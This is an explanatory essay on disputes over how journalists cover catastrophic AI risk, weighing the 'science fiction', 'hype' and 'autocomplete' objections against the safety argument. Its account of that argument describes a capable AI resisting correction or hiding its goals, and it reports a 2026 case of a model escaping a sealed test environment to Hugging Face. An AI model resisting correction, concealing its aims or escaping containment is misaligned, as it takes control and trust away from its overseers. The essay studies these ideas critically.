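# Complaints by AI safety researchers that journalists dismiss catastrophic AI risk

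## What the complaint says and how it can be tested

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI could cause mass death or a comparable disaster, a possibility usually called catastrophic AI risk. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Safety advocates, meaning the researchers, writers and campaigners who argue that the danger deserves priority, have complained for years that journalists dismiss it without answering the argument for it. Other critics of the press complain that journalists repeat warnings of doom too readily.

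Shakeel Hashim has stated the safety advocates' complaint about as plainly as anyone. He edits Transformer, a newsletter about AI, and in late 2024 he also worked at Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds journalism on the subject. In Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, he wrote that most journalists meet any mention of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", and that many take it for a marketing stunt or a science-fiction fantasy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all or nearly all of what a human can do. The essay, which first ran at Nieman Lab, a site about the future of news, compares this reaction with early coverage of climate change. After the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988, journalists spent decades giving both sides of a question that scientists had largely settled. The comparison favors Hashim's side a little, because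 AI researchers in 2024 had no such consensus about AGI.

He was more careful in conversation. When Daniel Filan (2025), in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, interviewed him for a podcast on AI safety research, Hashim called journalists' scepticism "very justified", because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. What he wanted was for reporters to treat AGI as a hypothetical and follow it through: if it arrived in two years, what would happen to the economy, to politics, to the risk of catastrophe? Filan had noticed that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI, while no columnist seemed to ask whether Harris or Trump would handle an AI catastrophe better. Hashim thought journalists filed the whole subject under "kooky interesting ideas". Filan offered a parallel: magazines profile Christians who expect the end times, but nobody writes a column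 on which candidate would bring the second coming sooner. (A few days after the recording, a column of roughly the kind Filan had missed did appear, and he added a note to the transcript. Impressions of "the media" go out of date quickly.)

Hashim was mostly talking about AGI arriving soon, which is a different claim from AGI killing people. A journalist can accept one and doubt the other. Safety advocates often conflate the two claims when they complain, and so do the people who respond to them.

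Many of the people who make this complaint are rationalists, effective altruists, or both. Rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, where they worked out many of the arguments about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, wrote the community's central text, the Sequences. Sean Goedecke, who has read all of it, puts it at over a million words. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors are large funders of AI safety work. Many people who worry about AI risk belong to neither community, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. "Doomer" is the usual unfriendly name for anyone who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

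### The argument that journalists are said to ignore

Safety advocates word their argument in many ways, but most versions pass through four steps:

1. AI may come to surpass humans at most or all intellectual work.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that a system's makers intend.
3. A more capable system with other goals could defeat attempts to correct it.
4. A failure of this kind might not allow a second try.

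Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, makes a simple argument that AI may surpass humans. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass the human level. He grants that the curve will flatten eventually but sees no reason why it should flatten just before that point. He was replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who objects in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. His view has been a poor guide to forecasting. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that bigger models would overcome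 their trouble with counting trophies on a table, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's point about experiment is harder to dismiss, since even a perfect reasoner has to wait for experimental results.

The claim about goals comes from the way engineers build these systems. They adjust a modern AI's internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it. Several different sets of goals could earn the same scores in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that uses contraception. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three critics at the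 AI company Mechanize, counter the analogy with the everyday behaviour of AI systems that people already use. A safety advocate can reply that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one, but that reply invites the charge that the claim is unfalsifiable.

Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or rewrites it, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, or to hide that it needed any. If it resisted successfully, the usual engineering routine of failing, learning and rebuilding would stop at the first failure. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a critic restates this part of the argument in much stronger words, saying that superintelligence is inevitable, will outclass humans completely, and will kill everyone before anyone can mount a defence. The paraphrase is hostile but not absurd, given the title Yudkowsky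 and Soares chose for their book. Other safety advocates say "could" rather than "will", and attach a probability.

The difference matters because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, granted the steps before it, the whole argument has about a 6% chance of holding. At 90% per step, it has about a 66% chance. So a writer who shows that catastrophe is far from certain has answered Yudkowsky and Soares, but has hardly answered a safety advocate who worries about a 6% risk. To refute the whole argument, a critic has to show that at least one step has a probability close to zero.

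### Dismissal, disagreement and silence

Safety advocates object to three ways of avoiding that work. One is to call the danger science fiction, as Philip Ball (2026) does in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. According to the line beneath it, people who work in AI are not gurus, most of their predictions have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. These points matter when someone asks to be believed because of their job title, but they have no bearing on whether training produces the intended goals.

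Another is the hype explanation, the claim that people issue or spread these warnings because doing so helps sell AI or otherwise serves the industry. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, is a clear example. Seymour reads insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) rejects this version and two others: that the warnings distract from present harms, and that they help bring about rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

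The last dismissal treats the belief as the creed of a cult. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, ended her spring 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, with the line "Doomsday cultists don't question their own predictions." The article contains the other two dismissals as well. She defines a doomer as someone who has watched or read too much science fiction, and she says Sam Altman of OpenAI talks about danger because "the paranoia is the marketing". But she also gives reasons for disagreeing. She faults the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, for an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems. She says the letter offered no evidence that current models posed an existential threat and did not weigh the downsides of a pause. Because one article can contain both dismissal and reasoned disagreement,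 it makes more sense to judge each passage separately than to classify the whole article.

It is not hard to find scholars who dispute the case for catastrophic AI risk without dismissing it, although the complaint is about journalists. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the case to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, divides it into three steps (intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment), and disputes each one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the tacit assumptions underlying the whole literature. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy. In the same post, he defends Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, against what Marcus describes as lies about Coxon's career.

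People who make this complaint can easily confuse reasoned disagreement with dismissal, as an exchange on an effective altruism forum shows. In *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a new employee of Tarbell complained that many outlets treated talk of AGI as "mere marketing hype", and linked to two articles as examples. A commenter replied that both articles gave evidence and that the employee just disagreed with their conclusions. The employee largely conceded the point, adding that the hype claim was "not baseless". Another commenter said that an article could be excellent whether it argued that AI is nothing but fancy autocomplete or that its capabilities will explode by 2027. The complaint, this commenter said, should be about articles that give no reasons and fill the space with rewritten press releases or distaste for Silicon Valley.

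A lack of coverage is weak evidence of what journalists think about catastrophic AI risk. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode with Soares released in March 2026, opened with the observation that people had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Editors may drop a subject out of contempt, but they may also drop it because nothing new has happened or because nobody is free to write about it. Few journalists cover AI. Hashim estimated in early 2025 that about 20 worldwide did so full-time and perhaps 100 part-time.

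### The opposite complaint

Weiss-Blatt thinks the safety advocates have the problem backwards. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she describes a press flooded with doomsday scenarios in the months after ChatGPT appeared, including a June 2023 Time cover that read "The End of Humanity". Tabloids had always run such stories, but she had already written at Techdirt that she was alarmed to see The New York Times and Time give space to the same fears, including an essay by Yudkowsky that contemplated airstrikes on rogue data centres.

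Her explanation is mainly commercial. Threatening news draws readers. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst cases for AI drew five times as many readers as its companion on best cases, and an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it ran. She also cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines were about helpful or otherwise positive uses. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many of the other headlines were about extinction and how many were about cheating students or lost jobs.

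Her other complaint is that reporters quote the warnings but leave out the movements behind them and the donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom she holds responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to ask, in every story about out-of-control AI, who is giving the warning, what frameworks shaped it, and who pays for the work. These are reasonable questions. But she also calls the doom scenarios "riddled with holes", and the closest she comes to identifying one is saying that rationalists and effective altruists extrapolate present trends indefinitely.

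Similar complaints multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Karl Bode, 2026) says that the tech industry got the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday talk. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Émile Torres, 2026) complains that journalists keep giving a platform to people whose worldview the journalists do not understand. Torres, a member of the movement until 2019 and now a fierce critic of it, calls that worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven linked ideologies that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Ioan Marc Jones, 2026) says that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence" when an AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20%.

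A safety advocate could agree with that last sentence. Hashim and Weiss-Blatt would be equally annoyed by an article that puts extinction in the headline but never explains why anybody expects it. Hashim would want the article to take the hypothetical seriously, while Weiss-Blatt would want it to cover the network and its money.

Journalists also disagree among themselves. The Columbia Journalism Review has described prominent technology writers, including Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman, urging colleagues to take AGI seriously, alongside the more skeptical view of the critic Max Read. In September 2026, two magazines of the American left took opposite sides within two days. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in The Nation, called for fear and aggressive regulation, and then Jacobin published Seymour's article on the sales pitch. With coverage this mixed, anyone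 can find examples to support either complaint. People committed to a side also tend to see the same coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect, so two honest readers may collect quite different examples.

### Four questions for a disputed article

Four questions make it possible to argue about particular articles instead of collections.

One fair test is whether people who hold the argument would recognise the writer's account of it. Barnett and colleagues object that safety advocates have no standard argument and no single text to answer, and they have a point. A journalist who gets one named person's version right has therefore done enough, even if another safety advocate would put it differently. Some versions are still inaccurate by any standard. Bode mocks the press for telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about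 to kill everyone. Whether the press or Bode introduced the idea of awareness, none of the argument's four steps requires awareness or malice.

An article engages with the argument if it states it recognisably and gives a reason for or against at least one premise. The reason need not be a good one. Pinker's objection to the idea of intelligence as a quantity counts, and would count even if evidence from every later model had refuted it. The bar has to be low because a higher one would treat writers who engaged with the argument but disagreed as having ignored it.

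*Do motive or association stand in for a reason?* Motive attribution means explaining why someone holds a view instead of addressing whether it is true. Naming a campaigner's donors does not do this by itself. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) complains that opponents dismiss AI warnings as a paid "psyop", but he grants that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism like any powerful interest. Motive is relevant whenever someone asks to be believed on authority, as a resigning insider does to some extent, but it becomes a substitute for a reason when the article stops there. Writers can use association the same way, by linking a belief to disreputable people and letting readers infer that the belief is wrong. Rationalists still say a 2021 New York Times article about Slate Star Codex did this.

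*Is the piece news, opinion or a review?* A news reporter mostly tells readers what happened and who said what, so reporters needn't refute step three themselves, but it is fair to ask whether they quoted anyone who gave a reason. A columnist who calls the danger a fantasy should give readers that reason directly. A reviewer should explain the book's argument before judging its prose or its authors. The distinction also keeps reporters from being blamed for what other people write. Pinker is an academic who wrote in an opinion magazine, Bode wrote on his own site, and Jones's article first appeared on the site of Pull The Plug, a grassroots movement against the harms of AI. At most publications an editor writes the headlines, so the most contemptuous words on the page may not be the writer's.

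The AI ethics camp, made up of researchers and advocates who focus on harms AI already causes, makes the sorting harder. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that they favour regulation too, but have often written off AGI as a science-fiction story or a scam. A reporter who quotes them is quoting a real party to the dispute, but it is still fair to check whether the quotation contains a reason.

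### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the argument about the press relies on individual cases. A case can show that a newspaper printed a given sentence about certain people on a given date. It can also settle how an article covered the argument for catastrophic risk, provided one reads the article itself and not an angry summary of it. Even a hundred cases cannot show how common such articles are if safety advocates chose them out of annoyance.

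Finding out how newspapers usually cover the risk requires a content analysis, in which researchers define a sample of texts in advance and code every one by fixed rules so that they can count features of the coverage. The result depends heavily on the rules. A coder who records only whether an article mentions extinction will find many mentions but won't learn whether anyone explained the risk, and counts of mentions and explanations would support opposite sides of the dispute. The Financial Times essay was the most-read story of its day, which shows what readers wanted that day but very little about what newspapers usually print.

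A survey can show what AI researchers believe, but not whether they are right. If many of them give extinction a serious probability, a journalist who describes the belief as confined to a sect has made a factual mistake, even if the researchers are wrong about the risk. Survey results also depend on who chose to answer and how the questions were worded.

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, and safety advocates say that ridicule keeps the public from worrying. Both claims are about cause and effect, so testing them requires an experiment rather than a collection of articles or a poll. Experimenters can randomly assign some readers to an article about extinction and others to something else, then compare how much each group worries about bias or lost jobs. Because assignment is random, the article is the likely cause of any difference, but the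 result may not hold for other readers, for other articles, or beyond the few minutes after reading.

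## Whether "science fiction" and "hype" answer the argument

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called within days of one another for slower AI development because they feared that the technology might endanger humanity. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over the same fear. Columnists asked why anyone would say that a product they were selling might kill their customers. Many answered with some version of the claim that the warnings were hype. These versions differ, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

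### Selling, distracting and capturing

The simplest version of the hype argument is that warnings of danger help sell AI because they imply power, which customers and investors pay for. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both eyeing trillion-dollar stock market debuts, and that investors who pay so much expect the most powerful technology in history. A program that can wipe out civilisation can presumably also handle routine work such as email. But Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he names are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay for the message, they seem to prefer to show an assistant that helps with ordinary tasks, such as organising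 a book club. A defender of the argument could reply that the warnings are aimed at investors rather than the consumers who see the commercials.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, calls the practice "doom marketing" and says it targets a wider audience of investors, business partners, consumers and the state. He thinks some awareness of doom marketing may have helped keep the press from repeating the extinction claim every time a worried employee quit. If he is right, the hype explanation has influenced which warnings reporters thought worth covering.

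Seymour, writing in Jacobin, calls all this "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A podcast from Vice's technology desk later discussed it with him in connection with AI that fires nuclear missiles or turns everyone into paperclips. The term describes a real failing, which is to accept a company's account of what its product can do without checking it, and change only the verdict from wonderful to terrible. But calling a claim criti-hype shows only that the critic and the company share a premise, which may be true.

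The claim that talk of existential risk is a distraction doesn't depend on sales. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that whatever the executives believe, such talk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Ball borrows the word "smokescreen" from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. Academics make the same charge. El Louadi, citing Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, says the story of an imminent takeover serves an "ideological function", and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes extinction as a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows current problems.

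In the version about regulation, fear of AI leads to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) says that strict licensing, costly compliance, and thresholds based on how much computing power a developer uses may all raise barriers to small firms and open-source projects, depending on how legislators design the rules. On the libertarian right, Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

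These versions of the hype charge conflict. Warnings of extinction would prevent regulation if they distract legislators, but would bring it about if they help big companies capture the regulators. *Deep Hype* says that talk of extreme futures reinforces "calls for unregulated progress", while *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* says that it supports demands for stringent licensing. Critics can reconcile the two by saying that bad rules crowd out good ones, and then the dispute is about particular bills, which anyone can read. But a critic who would count both a new law and the lack of one as confirmation is no longer testing the idea.

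*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) shows how far this can go. It examines an essay in which Amodei explained why he usually talked about AI's risks and not its benefits. He said, among other reasons, that a company praising its own technology can sound like a propagandist and that he disliked leaders who talk like prophets. The paper interprets this modesty as "one more performance of reasonableness", which makes his vision of the future more credible. That may be a fair account of how the essay affects readers, but it would be useless as a test of sincerity, because boasting and modesty would both count against him.

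In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall suspects a different group, the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) whom he calls the "REL nexus". He observes that they are everywhere, both among the people building AI and among those sounding the alarm. He is right about the overlap, but it is hard to reconcile with the commercial explanation, since people who joined an industry because of a belief can hardly have made up that belief to help the industry.

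### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander replied to the idea of a conspiracy to raise the companies' stock prices. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the outsiders, he cites a survey of mostly academic AI researchers, over half of whom put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. He also notes that Hinton quit Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and that Bengio took up activism the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI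 in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

All this is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, since people do not usually risk $2 million to promote a former employer. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's further claim that insiders are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm. Testing that claim would require the rate of alarm in each group, and a list of people who quit in protest includes only worried people. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he left Google. Academics may also benefit when people think their field is important, but discounting their warnings for that reason would mean discounting almost any scientist's warnings.

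Amodei is Alexander's strongest example on timing. A 62-page record survives of an October 2013 strategy debate between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, where he and Christiano made up the safety team, and he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be brought to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to how to raise more money.

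That record is hard to explain as marketing, since Amodei had nothing to market in 2013. Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when he had a hugely successful product, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. By September 2026 he was warning again. If fear sold the product, one would expect him to have warned more as he had more to sell, but for some years he warned less. The same facts also fit the explanation that he found fear useful for attracting backers and recruits, and unhelpful once he had to deal with customers and regulators.

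The evidence is mixed on whether the plots would be stupid. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings, and Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" already, so frightening the public further would be an odd way to win it over. But according to the caption under the lead picture of Seymour's article, years of such talk have not hurt business. Neither fact settles much, because stock prices and investment move for many reasons. The companies' conduct is slightly better evidence. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill against catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Companies that had frightened the public to get such rules would have had reason to welcome them. Many of the richest people in the industry have not spread the fear either. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped,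 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it hysterical, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

Alexander has a strong case against a deliberate plot, but the columnists of 2026 mostly did not allege one, so showing that the warnings are sincere does not refute them. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Ball thinks both men acted in good faith. Lennard sets the question of belief aside, and Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

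The remaining claim is that the warnings are useful to the industry, but usefulness explains a belief only if something connects the two. The connection Seymour offers is that people who think AI could end the world can tell themselves, and their investors, that careful people must build it before careless ones do. Fear of what Google might do with its laboratory DeepMind was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, so belief in the danger helped to create the companies that now profit from AI. This history is plausible, and Alexander's evidence about Amodei fits it rather well, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

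### When a speaker's motive matters

Suppose an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger existed, because warnings attract money. His warning would then carry no information. The weight of a statement as evidence is the chance that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. A commercial motive pushes that ratio towards one. If it is exactly one, a listener who gave extinction a 5% chance before the warning should still give it 5% afterwards. The motive is a reason to disregard the warning, but she should lower her estimate only if she has reason to think that executives warn more readily when there is no danger.

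If Amodei's interest in selling AI makes his warnings worthless as testimony, Huang's interest in selling chips makes his reassurances worthless too. Resignations also carry more weight than press releases because people are less likely to give a warning that costs them money if they don't believe it.

How much this matters depends on what the listener is relying on. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Nobody else can inspect that number, so anyone who repeats it is asking readers to trust him, and Ball is right to complain that hardly any journalist asked how Hubinger arrived at it. Ball is also right to object when Senator Bernie Sanders says you would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts, because people who build a technology may know little about what it will do to society.

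Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, takes the objection further. He complains that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. This is a fair criticism of reporters who interview an AI researcher and then say "wow". But Ball overreaches when he concludes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities. Researchers can test whether training produces the intended goals, and the results will be the same whether a magazine frames the question as technical or political.

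Behaviour is usually a better guide to sincerity than motive. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) examines what Amodei proposed in September 2026: outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" to models, common safety standards, limits on the pace of progress and government regulation. Legum finds the proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic has slowed its development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, has said that to a newcomer, executives who say their technology might destroy the world and then build it must either be psychopaths or not believe what they say. (Seymour's account of the race is a third possible explanation.) Reporters should press executives on this inconsistency, but it applies to a few people who run companies and is no reason to doubt a professor who isn't developing a model.

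### Whether extinction is the distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim as a formal argument to see if it holds. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves.
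- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future systems.

Another premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from today's harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts from anything.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that talk of catastrophic AI risk is hype that distracts from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they played the risks down. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same month he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. A 2023 review by the blogger Erich Grunewald found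 that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and funding for organisations in the field. Swoboda and colleagues also think that scaring people is risky for a company, because frightened voters and officials tend to want more regulation now. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may help people today but do nothing about extinction.

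The evidence is thin, consisting of a handful of laws, one blogger's review and some searches. Nobody can tell from Newsom's signature what California would have done if no one had mentioned extinction. Experiments can measure the effect on individual readers more directly. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which asked for the pause in 2023. By the reasoning above, his affiliation is a reason to check the examples, which anyone can do because the bills are public.

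Even proof that talk of extinction distracts from known harms would not show that the danger is unreal. How much attention extinction deserves depends largely on how likely it is. A regulator would be wasting time on a one-in-a-billion chance, but it would be strange to call a one-in-ten chance of extinction a distraction. A writer who makes the distraction charge therefore needs a separate argument that the probability is low. Lennard's column does not provide one. She says that known harms go unaddressed, which may be true however likely extinction is.

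### Resemblance to a film

The "science fiction" label has the same gap. Jacobin illustrated Seymour's article with a still from *Terminator 2*. During a discussion of advanced AI on X in December 2025, the podcast host Will Menaker asked what would happen if China developed "time travel or warp speed" first. Films have shown robots exterminating humanity, but they also showed video calls and people on the Moon before either happened. An idea's appearance in films has no bearing on whether it is true.

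Resemblance to science fiction could matter indirectly, if people believed in the danger only because of films. Ball says the industry draws on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, and Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told him that the warnings tap "our very primal fears". Those are good explanations of why such stories spread, but they don't refute the case itself, which writers such as Bostrom built on the difference between a system's abilities and its goals. *Deep Hype* puts extinction next to a manifesto about uploading minds and roaming the universe, and treats both as fictions about the future. But the two forecasts rest on different premises, so someone can think that training may go wrong and still find uploaded minds absurd.

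A better, related objection is that no AI system has ever seized a country or wiped out a species, so nobody can calculate how often such things happen. El Louadi accordingly ranks the evidence for misaligned superintelligence below the evidence for lost jobs and concentrated power, which people can already observe. Ball says Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". This objection seriously weakens precise estimates, including reassuringly small ones. It does not show that the true probability is low, since having no data is a reason to be unsure.

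The long record of failed predictions of the end of the world gives less reason than it might seem to assign extinction a low probability, because no one would be left to record a correct prediction. The record is a better guide to lesser catastrophes, since plenty of people would survive a disaster that killed a hundred million. History contains some disasters on that scale, though none that an AI caused by itself.

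Parts of the argument have precedents, even if the whole has none. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in a sealed environment got out and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball objects to reports that it had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball says the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell's point is correct, and reporters should have included it. But Ball concedes a lot by adding the condition about paying attention, because safety advocates worry that operators will make mistakes and that a more capable system will leave them less time to notice.

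### Autocomplete

Many left-wing writers don't address any of this because they don't think AI can do very much. In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. The Nation had written that AI knows things only as "a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5". The New Republic said chatbots "simply 'predict' the next word", and The New York Review of Books said they "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of old text. N+1 said they lacked "judgment, let alone intelligence". The novelist Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

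Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" with Timnit Gebru and two others in 2021. The phrase describes systems that string words together without reference to their meaning. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. As Kagan-Kans says, no improvement in performance could refute her claim, because it is a philosophical claim about meaning. Magazine writers repeat the claim as if it were a measurement of what the software can do.

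He compares this with an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" ignores what a system has to represent in order to predict well across billions of cases. He adds that the description is also out of date, since companies now also train models by rewarding preferred answers and step-by-step reasoning. The comparison shows that a modest-sounding mechanism doesn't imply a modest effect. It is weaker as a comparison of evidence, because climate scientists had decades of measurements behind their forecasts and nobody has comparable measurements for superintelligence.

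The collection is limited because Kagan-Kans chose the sentences. He also grants that The New Yorker, New York magazine and The New York Times are much more open-minded, as are many left-wing politicians. Sanders, for example, had begun warning about AI by then. Kagan-Kans's harshest example is N+1's prediction in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, three companies had released much stronger models.

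Merchant answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He writes that polls show Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions have stopped data centres, AI laws have won majorities in several states, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Left-liberal critics did much of that work. This evidence bears on whether the left is politically effective, but Kagan-Kans's charge was that left-wing magazines describe the technology wrongly, and a campaign can win a vote on data centres even if it describes AI wrongly. Merchant also questions motives to some extent, wondering whether such accusations come from a wish to change the terms of the debate and introducing Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter.

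He does not hold the crude view himself. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast he said he would not call AI useless and accepted that it can write code. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found his rebuttal persuasive but still mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans, worried that the left was making itself irrelevant to a public that takes AI seriously. A writer at the site Aftermath took the opposite side, citing Merchant for the view that most of this conversation "serves as advertising". This extends the hype explanation from people who say that AI could kill everyone to people who say that it works.

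This dispute is mainly about what AI can do, and only secondarily about catastrophe. If AI were only autocomplete and always would be, the argument for catastrophic risk would fail at its first step, so the objection does address a premise. But the objection is weaker than it used to be. The word "autocomplete" no longer tells a reader what a system can or cannot do, even if a system that solves the Navier–Stokes problem turns out not to understand fluids.

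### Critics who dispute a premise

Seymour attacks a better-defended premise in his sales-pitch article. He says a language model doesn't have goals any more than a thermostat does. He calls it a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no persistence over time. Researchers may describe it as having goals because the description predicts its outputs, but he argues that they then mistake a convenient description for a real cause and imagine that the "goal" will generate further goals such as self-preservation.

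The slide Seymour describes is a real danger for careless writers, but his argument proves less than he wants. A chess program has no inner life either, yet its opponent can safely predict that it will defend its queen, because positions with a queen tend to lead to wins. A safety advocate needs only a similar prediction, that a capable system trained to finish tasks will act to prevent interruptions. A program that calls the model repeatedly and saves its notes can supply persistence. Seymour grants that talk of goals predicts well in tested circumstances, but his point about thermostats doesn't settle what happens in untested ones.

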